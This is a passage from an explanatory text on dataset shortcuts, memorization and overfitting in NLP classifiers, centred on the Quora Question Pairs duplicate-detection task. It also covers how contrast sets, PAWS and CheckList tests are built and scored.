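Testing tens of thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues apply a correction that sets it at about 5. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if 75% of its occurrences have the same label. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%, and a word that occurs fewer than 25 times can't reach the threshold. Some of the most significant words in SNLI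 are ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there", which earlier searches for extreme percentages would have missed.

Word counts don't show how the words of one question relate to those of the other. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, looked for such relations automatically. Without using the labels, they fitted a grammar that generates both questions from a single tree. Each end point of the tree is either a pair of aligned words, such as "why/how" when one question has "why" and the other has "how", or a word paired with a blank when only one question contains it. They then found the most probable tree for each pair of questions and treated every branch as a feature that a pair either has or lacks. Finally, they ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pair has the feature reduces uncertainty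 about the label.

The method is slow on long texts, so Friedman and colleagues used only shorter pairs, which make up about 70% of QQP. They trained on about 65,000 of them, half duplicates and half not. The table shows some of the highest-ranking patterns and BERT's accuracy on held-out pairs that contain them.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Training pairs | Share with that label | BERT on cue-consistent pairs | BERT on cue-breaking pairs |
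|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same discussion topic, e.g. "world war" | duplicate | 2,179 | 82.9% | 98.4% | 56.9% |
| How-to questions | duplicate | 9,684 | 66.2% | 90.3% | 71.2% |
| Same question word | duplicate | 17,264 | 60.3% | 90.3% | 75.0% |
| Different question word | not duplicate | 3,348 | 70.8% | 87.4% | 81.2% |
| Word added | not duplicate | 23,987 | 60.7% | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| Word removed | not duplicate | 21,299 | 61.6% | 85.4% | 86.8% |

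Several of these patterns are forms of word overlap, since a shared question word raises overlap and an added word lowers it. More surprisingly, pairs about certain topics, including New Year's resolutions, a third world war and the 2016 presidential election, are usually duplicates. Friedman and colleagues don't explain this, but Quora released the data soon after the election, when many people had probably been asking the same few questions about it.

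A rare cue can be as informative as a common one. Based on the counts in the table, knowing whether a pair has one of the discussion topics reduces uncertainty about the label by about 0.012 bits on average. Knowing whether both questions use the same question word reduces that uncertainty by about 0.011 bits, even though this pattern is eight times as common.

BERT does much worse on cue-breaking pairs for the three patterns that predict "duplicate". For removed words, it does slightly better on the cue-breaking pairs, so Friedman and colleagues' statement that models do worse on the counter-examples for every feature isn't quite right. A large gap also doesn't prove that BERT uses the cue, because two different questions about Donald Trump, for example, may be hard to tell apart for other reasons. Friedman and colleagues edited examples to test particular cues in SNLI, but not in QQP.

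### Why training picks up these cues

Take the invented dataset from the previous section, in which word overlap gives the right label for 90% of the pairs, and suppose that a classifier starts by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69. If it learns to give a probability of 0.9 to whichever label the overlap suggests, its average loss falls to

0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.33

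So a rule that requires only counting shared words removes more than half of the loss.

The first training steps strongly favor this rule. A pair's effect on the parameters depends on how far the probability of its correct label is from 1. At the start, that distance is 0.5 for every pair, so the cue-consistent pairs outweigh the cue-breaking ones by nine to one. As the classifier comes to rely on overlap, the effect of each cue-consistent pair shrinks and that of each cue-breaking pair grows. The two groups balance when the classifier gives the label predicted by overlap a probability of 0.9, because nine pairs that are each off by 0.1 then offset one pair that is off by 0.9.

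From that point on, training on the exceptions can't make the classifier rely less on overlap. It can only make the classifier learn other features of the text that distinguish them, or memorize them one by one. But the exceptions may have little in common. One pair may differ in a country, another in a year and another in who did what to whom, so each feature helps with only a fraction of them.

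QQP has very few non-duplicate pairs whose questions use the same words, and these are the examples that would teach a classifier about word order. If 20% of the roughly 1,000 same-word pairs are non-duplicates, there are about 200 of them, or one in every 2,000 pairs in the dataset. A classifier that assigned each of these a 0.8 probability of being a duplicate would add less than 0.001 to its average loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that QQP has too few such examples for models to learn that word order matters.

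Gardner, Merrill and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A dataset of long texts seldom contains two examples that differ in just one feature, so a rule whose output rarely changes when one feature changes can fit the data perfectly. Many measures of simplicity count such rules as simple. If a training procedure tends to produce simple rules, it may therefore produce one that ignores small but important changes, such as "adult" to "kid". The researchers don't show that BERT's training has this tendency.

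Pretrained models may instead associate shared words with shared meaning before they see any labelled pairs. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by rephrasing natural language inference as the task BERT was pretrained on, guessing a hidden word. Without labelled examples, BERT showed no bias toward either label. A few examples were enough to bias it toward "implies", and balancing them by overlap partly prevented this. At least for inference, the bias seems to come from fine-tuning, although pretraining may have made the cue easy to pick up.

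### Should a single feature predict the label?

Using a cue isn't a mistake just because the cue is easy to learn. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should give any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels, each would have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark.

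They explain departures from this ideal with a simple model of biased data collection. A person draws examples from a balanced source but, whenever an example has a certain feature and the label "no", rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every "yes" example with the feature that the person keeps, there will be 1 − r "no" examples. The probability of "yes" given the feature is therefore

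1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0, the probability 1/(2 − r) is 0.5. To reach the 80% that Zhang and colleagues found among same-word pairs in QQP, r would have to be 0.75, which is equivalent to removing three of every four non-duplicates with matching words. Quora didn't do this, but adding non-duplicates with mostly different wording had a similar effect. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help, because the probability stays the same while the evidence for the association grows.

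Gardner, Merrill and colleagues apply their statistic to single words, and admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. If "both questions have the same words" counts as one, QQP fails the test by a wide margin. With p̂ = 0.8, n = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.37 (the share of duplicates in QQP), z is about 28.

They also checked whether models learn to associate single words with labels. They gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. On average, the model gave the label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the high-scoring words. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the words may have less influence in a full sentence.

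The competency view implies that a test of understanding should have as many duplicates as non-duplicates among question pairs with the same words. This is sensible for a test, because a classifier then can't pass by counting matching words, but real questions aren't balanced this way. People who want to know the same thing often use the same words, so a detector that ignored word overlap would lose useful evidence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept a similar point about film reviews, saying that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately.

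### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to treating all such features alike. They separate features that are irrelevant to the label from features that a reader needs but that don't settle the answer. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, while the word "not" is needed. Their distinction uses two probabilities:

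- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

An irrelevant feature has low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for the label "contradiction", because removing it usually changes how the two sentences relate, but a low probability of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that this definition may be too strict for language, where context can alter the effect of almost any word. A model shouldn't necessarily ignore a feature that is spurious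 in this sense.

They class word overlap in natural language inference as a necessary feature. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence removes the implication. Most other replacements also remove it, though replacing "the actor" with "an actor" does not.

Word overlap also has a high probability of necessity for duplicate questions, but only because the replacements are random. "How do I learn the guitar?" and "How can I learn the guitar?" are duplicates, and replacing "guitar" with "piano" or "alphabet" in one of them lowers the overlap and makes them different questions. A careful paraphrase can remove nearly all the shared words without changing the meaning, as Quora's pair about the most populous state shows, so a high probability of necessity doesn't mean that every duplicate needs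 high overlap.

The probability of sufficiency for word overlap is harder to estimate because there are many ways to make two questions share more words. Copying one question in full always produces a duplicate, but copying it with "adult" changed to "kid" doesn't. In Zhang and colleagues' word swaps, matching words produced a paraphrase about a third of the time. That is far from sufficient, though the figure is only a rough guide because they started from single questions and the definition requires starting from non-duplicate pairs.

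The topic that two questions share predicts the label in QQP, but it is irrelevant to whether the questions are duplicates. If somebody replaced "Donald Trump" with another politician in both questions, the correct label would usually stay the same. Replacing the name in only one question would usually change the label, because the questions would then be about different people.

How to test a classifier depends on whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary. If it is irrelevant, researchers can change it and check that the prediction stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test, as opposed to a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that should flip the label. An invariance test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because changing the feature often changes the right answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing examples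 that have the same feature but different labels. For duplicate questions, that means comparing duplicates and non-duplicates with equally high overlap.

Such a test can be misleading too, because the examples must differ in something besides the feature. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on two sets of high-overlap pairs in which the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. It got 12.9% right on HANS, the constructed test set McCoy and colleagues used, and 82.5% on ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They suggest that HANS is harder partly because it requires grammatical knowledge that MNLI rarely calls for, such as how the passive voice works.

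Rajaee and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gap may come from the last few matching words, and less from unfamiliar grammar. HANS pairs have complete overlap, whereas the MNLI pairs could have less. On SNLI, whose sentences were not built around such grammar, BERT got 13.3% of the pairs without an implication right at complete overlap and 83.0% right just below it. These figures are almost the same as those for HANS and MNLI.

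### Informative features and invariant labels

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues' test checks only whether a feature predicts the label. Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy example in *Informativeness and Invariance* to show that this is a different question from whether changing the feature would change the label.

His example uses short generated sentences such as "The pizza was delicious", each labeled positive or negative. Reviewers in the example tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each occur with probability (1 − α)/4. At α = 0.5, 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the word "pizza" is informative about the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its label.

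Conversely, a word can affect the label without predicting it by itself. Suppose that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, as in "The pizza wasn't disappointing" and "The pizza wasn't delicious". Then "wasn't" and "delicious" are each equally common under both labels, but changing either word flips the sentiment.

Eisenstein points out that this balance is very fragile. If negation is slightly more common in negative sentences, or if people negate less than half of the time, at least one of the words becomes informative. Ordinary language will therefore almost never meet the conditions for a competency problem, even when the data collectors have introduced no bias. This makes a correlation between a word and a label weak evidence that the word is a harmful cue. It also matters whether the label should depend on the word, and Eisenstein argues that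 deciding this requires knowledge of the task, not just the data.

In QQP, how often a question occurs in the dataset helps predict the label, but adding or deleting other pairs can't change whether two questions ask the same thing. Using this cue is therefore a mistake in any detector meant for new questions. Word overlap also helps predict the label, but changing it can change the correct answer, because replacing one of the shared words often produces a different question. If researchers balanced the pairs whose questions use the same words so that half were duplicates, matching words would no longer predict the label within that group, but the correct answer for each pair would still depend on what the words were and how they fit together.

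Eisenstein also argues that frequencies are more likely than basic facts about the language to change from one source of text to another. A classifier that relies on overlap is relying on a frequency, since the 80% of same-word pairs that are duplicates depends on how Quora chose the pairs. But it is a fact about English, true on any website, that changing "adult" to "kid" can turn a sentence into a different question. A detector can reasonably treat shared words as evidence of duplication, as long as a difference like this one can still change its answer.

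## How does a text classifier overfit its training examples?

A classifier overfits when it learns details that help only with the training pairs, such as the label that somebody happened to give an oddly worded pair. Word overlap is different because it can also help with new pairs. Large networks can memorize many such one-off details.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much a network can memorize. They took CIFAR-10, whose images each show one of ten kinds of object, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. A random label has no connection with its image, so a network can get it right only by memorizing it or by luck.

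An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters learned random labels for its training images with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network scored 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

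A network can memorize a random label the same way it memorizes an exception to a surface cue, by using something peculiar to that example, such as a rare combination of words in a text. When all the labels are random, it has to do this for every example, yet Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that training took only a small constant factor longer.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each described by d values. For the 404,290 pairs in QQP, 2n is about 809,000, and BERT has over a hundred million parameters. The proof is about a simpler network than BERT, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

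### The memorization score

With real labels, a classifier may get a training pair right because it stored that pair or because it learned something general. Vitaly Feldman proposed a way to tell these apart in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). His memorization score compares classifiers trained with an example to classifiers trained without it. For example i, as *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) writes it out,

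mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. A prediction is "correct" if it matches the label in the dataset, even if that label is a mistake.

QQP labels the pair "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" as "not duplicate", and *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* lists this label among those that seem wrong. Suppose developers train 100 classifiers with this pair and 95 answer "not duplicate", then train another 100 without it and 10 give that answer. The memorization score is the difference between the two rates, 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A pair that 99 in 100 classifiers get right whether or not they were trained on it has a score of 0.

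The score is closely related to the generalization gap. Averaged over the training set, its first term is the training accuracy and its second is the accuracy on examples left out of training. In the invented case, every pair has a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the lookup table and 0 for the overlap rule, which matches their gaps of 50 and 0 points.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score measures whether a model can generalize to the example from the rest of the data. If a network stores a pair that it would have got right anyway, the score is 0. This is a fair objection to using the score to measure what a network stores, but it matters less for detecting overfitting, which is a failure to generalize.

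Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so researchers train many models on random subsets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models on 80% of the data each, so about 80 models were trained on any given example and about 20 were not, and compared the two groups' losses instead of their accuracies. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), about 32% of ImageNet's training examples had an estimated memorization score of at least 0.3.

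Memorizing training examples can also help a classifier get new ones right. Feldman argues that a dataset contains many rare kinds of example, with too few of each for a model to learn a general pattern, so a model may have to memorize them to get close to the best possible accuracy. If only one training pair is about beekeeping, a classifier that stores it may get a similar test pair right. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* identified 1,462 test examples that depended heavily on particular training examples, and 1,298 of them depended on just one. A high memorization score is a reason to check an example's label, but not to delete the example.

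### BERT and wrong labels

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how BERT memorizes by training it on data with some wrong labels. Their task was named entity recognition, in which the model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or other entity, or as not part of a name. They randomly shuffled between 0% and 50% of the training labels. Because they knew which labels they had changed, they could track BERT's accuracy on the wrong labels separately. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

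Training went through three phases:

- **Fitting.** BERT learned general patterns, and its scores on the training and validation data both rose quickly.
- **Settling.** Both scores levelled off for several epochs (passes through the training data). BERT ignored the wrong labels so thoroughly that it matched them less often than a random guesser would.
- **Memorization.** BERT learned the wrong labels one by one. Its training score rose again and its validation score fell.

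With 30% label noise, BERT's validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. With no wrong labels, its validation score held up however long training lasted. The settling phase seems to come from pretraining, since a BERT with random starting parameters didn't have one and steadily learned the wrong labels.

During the settling phase, examples with wrong labels stand out because their loss is high. Tänzer and colleagues stopped training after four epochs and split the examples into a low-loss group and a high-loss group. At 30% label noise, 98% of the examples in the high-loss group had wrong labels, and the group contained 96% of all the wrong labels.

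BERT was also slow to learn from rare examples with correct labels. On one dataset, it needed about 25 examples of a type of name to predict that type at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy.

Random labelling mistakes are probably easier for BERT to ignore than those in QQP, some of which may follow labellers' habits that it can learn. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which BERT performed well despite artificial noise but did much worse with realistic mistakes that depended on the text.

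Later studies disagree about whether general patterns always come first. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on synthetic problems such as additions, some of which were given wrong answers. At first, the models answered even these problems correctly. They later memorized the wrong answers but stayed almost perfect on new problems. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports the same order in simple fully connected networks. With 40% label noise, the networks predicted the original label for 95.7% of the relabeled examples after five epochs, but had memorized nearly all the wrong labels after 200.

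However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order on arithmetic tasks, with models fitting the wrong labels faster than the clean ones. Each training update used the whole training set instead of a small batch, and the researchers suggest that a wrong label can then have a larger effect than a clean one. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) studied 12 text classification tasks and concluded that memorization is gradual and depends on the task. Tänzer and colleagues' three phases therefore describe BERT well on their datasets, but perhaps not every text classifier.

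*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* repeats the basic experiment on newer models and a task closer to duplicate detection. The researchers fine-tuned three language models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative after flipping some of the training labels. The table shows percent accuracy on a clean test set.

| Model | No labels flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
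| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

All three models lost less than four points at 20% noise and much more at 40%. Llama-2's best score came with 30% of the labels flipped, probably by chance, so differences of a few points in this table mean little. The losses also can't be compared with BERT's 0.9%, because Tänzer and colleagues measured that before memorization began.

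### Perfect training scores and double descent

A perfect training score can look like proof of overfitting. But in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' experiments, several networks with perfect training scores did very differently on new images:

| Network and training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels, randomly cropped images | 100.0 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
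| Inception, true labels | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Fully connected network with three hidden layers, true labels | 100.0 | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Inception, random labels | 100.0 | 9.8 | 90.2 |

Statisticians traditionally expected test error to fall and then rise as models grow, because a larger model first captures more of the real patterns and then starts to fit accidents of the training data. In many experiments, though, the error falls again if the model keeps growing, which is called double descent. According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), the error peaks when the model is barely able to fit the training set.

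A model just large enough to fit every training example, wrong labels included, can do so in essentially one way, and that fit may behave erratically on new examples. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, some of them simpler. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives this explanation for why test error falls a second time as models grow, noting that larger models can be more compressible. It also points out that this pattern, called double descent, occurs in linear models and that researchers had described it about three decades earlier.

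The second fall isn't guaranteed. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is no longer expected when developers stop training early, and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Developers have no reason to expect a fine-tuned BERT to trace the whole curve. But double descent shows that a model can fit every training label and still do well on new examples, so developers need fresh data to tell whether it has overfitted.

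A classifier with a larger gap between training and test accuracy can be the better one. Suppose one duplicate detector scores 100% in training and 90% on new pairs, while another scores 86% and 85%. The first has overfitted more, but it is the better detector for new pairs from the same source. A drop in test accuracy as training continues is a clearer sign of harm, as happened with BERT's validation score in the memorization phase.

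### The same question in training and test data

All these comparisons assume that the test examples are new to the classifier, which a random split of QQP by pair doesn't ensure.

QQP's 404,290 pairs contain 808,580 questions, counting repeats. Of the 537,933 different questions, 426,153 occur in only one pair, so the other 382,427 of the 808,580 (47%) are questions that occur in more than one pair. If 70% of the pairs go into the training set, a test question that occurs in one other pair has a 70% chance of also being in the training set, and one that occurs in three other pairs has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³). Counting repeats, at least about a third of the questions in the test set (0.47 × 0.7) should therefore be ones that the classifier trained on.

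A classifier trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) can overfit to individual questions. If a question occurred only in duplicate pairs during training, the classifier can learn to answer "duplicate" whenever that question appears, without comparing it with the other question. The answer will often be right on the test set too, because QQP pairs that share a question tend to have the same label.

*Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* compares splitting the data by pair with splitting it so that each question appears in only one set. The table gives the validation accuracy of a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word or phrase in the two questions.

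| Features | Split by pair | Split by question |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 73.5% | 64.2% |
| Also two-word phrases | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Also three-word phrases | 78.8% | 65.9% |

Always answering "not duplicate" scores 63.1%. The best of these models beat that baseline by nearly 16 points on its training questions but by less than three points on new ones. It counted the words of each question separately, so it had no direct way to use word overlap. It could only learn that certain words and phrases go with certain labels, and most of those associations didn't hold for new questions.

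The neural networks in the comparison, which predate BERT, lost about 10%. Models made of decision trees did equally well on both splits. Their 25 features were mostly counts of shared words and differences in length, which don't depend on having seen a question before. Splitting by question can therefore show that a classifier has memorized questions, but a classifier that relies on the overlap shortcut will still score well.

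Memorized questions may not explain the whole drop. The researchers attribute much of the linear models' drop to words that never occurred in training. They also prefer the split by pair, because people ask the same questions repeatedly and a detector on Quora would encounter some that it was trained on. That is a good reason to use that split to estimate accuracy on the site, but it is a poor test of whether a classifier can compare two questions that were not in its training data.

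In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) measured the overlap between training and test data in five other text datasets. For each test example, they found the training example with the most similar word counts, then averaged these similarities. The largest effect was in AIMed, a collection of biomedical texts in which classifiers must find interacting proteins. A random split often puts near-copies of one sentence in both the training and test sets, with different proteins marked. When the researchers kept all of a document's sentences in the same set, the average similarity fell from 97% to 67%. The F1 of BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, fell from 77.9 to 64.4, and two other networks also lost about 13 points.

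The effect was much smaller for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. BERT's accuracy was 85.0% on the test sentences least similar to the training set and 96.8% on the most similar, but these groups made up only 1.1% and 3.5% of the test set. When the researchers divided the sentences into four equal groups by similarity, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%. Their similarity measure is also crude, since it counts "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match.

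Even exact copies of training text in the test set don't always inflate a score. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes a model that checks translations of problems into formal language. No problem's identification number appeared in both the training and test sets, but 31.4% of the test rows still had the same problem text as a training row. Without those rows, the detection score fell only from 0.961 to 0.955. Developers therefore need to rescore a model without the overlapping examples to learn whether the overlap matters.

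### Reusing a test set

A research community can also overfit to a test set that no model has trained on. Suppose researchers try 100 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 10,000 test pairs. Each score has a standard error of 0.3 points. If the versions make independent errors, the highest score will be about 90.75%, and the researchers may publish that version as an improvement. In practice, similar versions make many of the same errors, so luck raises the top score by less. But if other groups build on that version and use the same test set, the overestimate can grow.

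In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in SQuAD, a dataset in which models answer questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They collected over 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard over several years, then made a new test set of 7,938 questions on 48 other articles from the original list. They used article text from the same period and gave the question writers nearly the same instructions.

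They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the old test score minus the model's true score on the old source. It measures the effect of reuse.
- The distribution gap is the difference between the true scores on the old and new sources.
- The rest is sampling error in the new test set, which was about 0.6 points.

On average, the models scored 1.5 F1 points lower on the new test set. F1 here measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct answer. As with Recht and colleagues' image classifiers, gains on the old test carried over to the new one. The relation was nearly linear, with each point gained on the old test corresponding to about 0.92 points on the new one.

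A slope below 1 is consistent with a small effect of reuse. XLNet, the best model, lost 2.7 points, while a much weaker one lost 0.7. But the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their score fell by 2.7 points too, from 95.1 to 92.4. They hadn't been tuned to the old test set, so the new questions were probably a little harder for high scorers in general.

SQuAD also has a public development set, which researchers had used even more heavily to choose models. Scores on it closely matched those on the official test set, except for three models, which had trained on the development set.

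Miller and colleagues then made three more test sets in the same way from other kinds of text. On average, the models lost 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers' own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so harder questions can't account for most of the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon.

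## How are paired and minimally edited test sets built and scored?

When Miller and colleagues' models lost accuracy on Reddit posts, the topics, style and questions had all changed at once. A minimally edited test changes as little as possible. Linguists have long used the same idea in minimal pairs such as "bat" and "pat", which differ in one sound and in meaning, showing that the difference between those sounds matters in English. To test a classifier, researchers write examples that differ in only a few words, decide on the correct label for each, and compare the classifier's answers.

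### A set built from one pair of questions

The table pairs an invented question, "How do I move from Canada to Australia?", with three versions of a second question. The overlap column shows the cosine similarity of the word counts, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for PAWS. The last column shows the output of a rule that labels a pair "duplicate" when the overlap is above 0.7.

| Second question | Correct label | Overlap | Overlap rule |
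|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "How can I move from Canada to Australia?" | duplicate | 0.88 | duplicate |
| Label-changing edit: "How can I move from Australia to Canada?" | not duplicate | 0.88 | duplicate |
| Label-preserving edit: "I live in Canada and want to settle in Australia. What should I do?" | duplicate | 0.50 | not duplicate |

The cosine's numerator is the sum, over all words, of the word's count in one question times its count in the other. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two questions' sums of squared counts. The original questions each have eight distinct words and share seven, so their cosine is 7/√(8 × 8), or 0.88. For the label-preserving edit, it is 6/√(8 × 18), or 0.50.

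The label-changing edit leaves the overlap unchanged, so the rule's prediction stays the same when it should change. The label-preserving edit lowers the overlap without changing what the person wants to know, and the rule's prediction wrongly changes. A good set needs both kinds of edit, because a classifier that always predicts "duplicate" would get the label-preserving edit right, and one that predicts "not duplicate" whenever the wording is unusual might get the label-changing edit right.

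Recording the overlap for every edit is useful because many label-changing edits alter it. Replacing "Australia" with "Austria" in the original second question also makes the pair a non-duplicate, but it lowers the overlap to 0.75. An overlap rule with a threshold of 0.8 would label the edited pair correctly even though it ignores which countries the questions name.

### Expert edits and crowd revisions

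Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators also write the edited examples. The creators should first list the language skills the dataset is supposed to test, then pick examples from the ordinary test set and change a few words in each, usually so that the correct label changes. Each original and its edits form one contrast set. For example, one dataset asks which of two events came first. In a sentence about a colonel whose career followed a normal course "once" NASA had picked her as an astronaut, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events.

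The edits should be small so that any surface cues in the original remain. No formula defines "small", so the researchers rely on expert judgment. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of about 1,000 examples took one person roughly a week of work. Edits to test grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the necessary change.

The editors of contrast sets don't look at any model's answers, since otherwise they would tend to collect that model's weaknesses. Researchers build adversarial examples differently, by searching for a change that alters a model's answer but not the correct one. Gardner and colleagues also advise against automating label-changing edits, because a program that could reliably change the correct label would usually have to be able to do the task already.

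Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used crowd workers instead of experts to edit film reviews, a method they call counterfactual revision. They gave each of 2,500 reviews to two workers, who had to revise it so that the opposite label fit, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers replaced adjectives, hinted at sarcasm, or changed a rating from three stars to eight. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%.

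For natural language inference, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, once for each of the two labels the original pair didn't have. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. A revision took four or five minutes and cost 65 cents.

Two workers who revised the same review often changed different words. Of the positions in a review that either worker changed, both changed only 25.5% on average. This figure was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. There is usually no single smallest edit, so a contrast set is a sample of many possible edits.

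### Word swaps and back translation in PAWS

PAWS needed far more examples than experts could write, so Zhang and colleagues generated candidates by computer and asked people to judge them. A program labels each word's part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organizations. It then rebuilds the sentence from left to right, filling each position with a word or name of the same type from the original. For example, it can turn "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York".

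A language model scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the 100 most probable at each step. It accepts the best new sentence only if its log-probability is no more than 3 below the original's, which makes it at least about a twentieth as probable if the logarithms are natural. Only about 3% of the candidates from QQP and Wikipedia remained, including 16,280 pairs from QQP.

People then checked the new questions without seeing the originals. They accepted 10,699, rejected 1,955, and corrected 3,626, mostly for small grammatical mistakes. Five raters judged whether each remaining question was a paraphrase of its source. The researchers kept the 12,665 pairs on which at least four of the five agreed, and 31.3% of these were paraphrases.

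Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences produced non-paraphrases 88% of the time. A classifier could score well on such a test by using the opposite shortcut, treating matching words as a sign of different meaning. To balance the labels, the researchers translated sentences into German and back, keeping results with an overlap of at least 0.9. Raters judged 94.9% of these to be paraphrases.

The researchers also paired swapped sentences with back-translated versions of the same source and inferred the labels from their existing judgments. In the final Wikipedia set, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases. The Quora set has no back translations because the translation system did poorly on questions, so always answering "not duplicate" scores about 69% on that set.

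PAWS isn't grouped into contrast sets, and Zhang and colleagues score it by accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve. But you can think of each pair in the Quora set as an edited version of a trivial duplicate, a question paired with itself.

### The three types of CheckList test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. The tester first lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and then tries to write three types of test for each ability.

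| Type of test | Example for duplicate questions | The classifier passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" | it answers "not duplicate" |
| Invariance | Replace a person's name with another in both questions | its answer stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Replace "England" with "Turkey" in only one of two questions about England's population | it answers "not duplicate" |

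Testers can write minimum functionality tests from scratch with templates. For example, filling in the question pair "Is [name] a [job]?" and "Is [name] an accredited [job]?" with 20 names and 10 jobs gives 200 cases. A language model can suggest words for the blanks, and the tester keeps the suitable ones. The score is the failure rate, the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. Cases from one template are nearly identical, though, so 200 failures may all have the same cause.

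An invariance test needs no labels, because it compares the classifier's answers before and after an edit. Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the answer changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1, so a tiny shift across the decision threshold doesn't count. Passing doesn't show that the answers are right, since a classifier that always answered "duplicate" would pass every invariance test.

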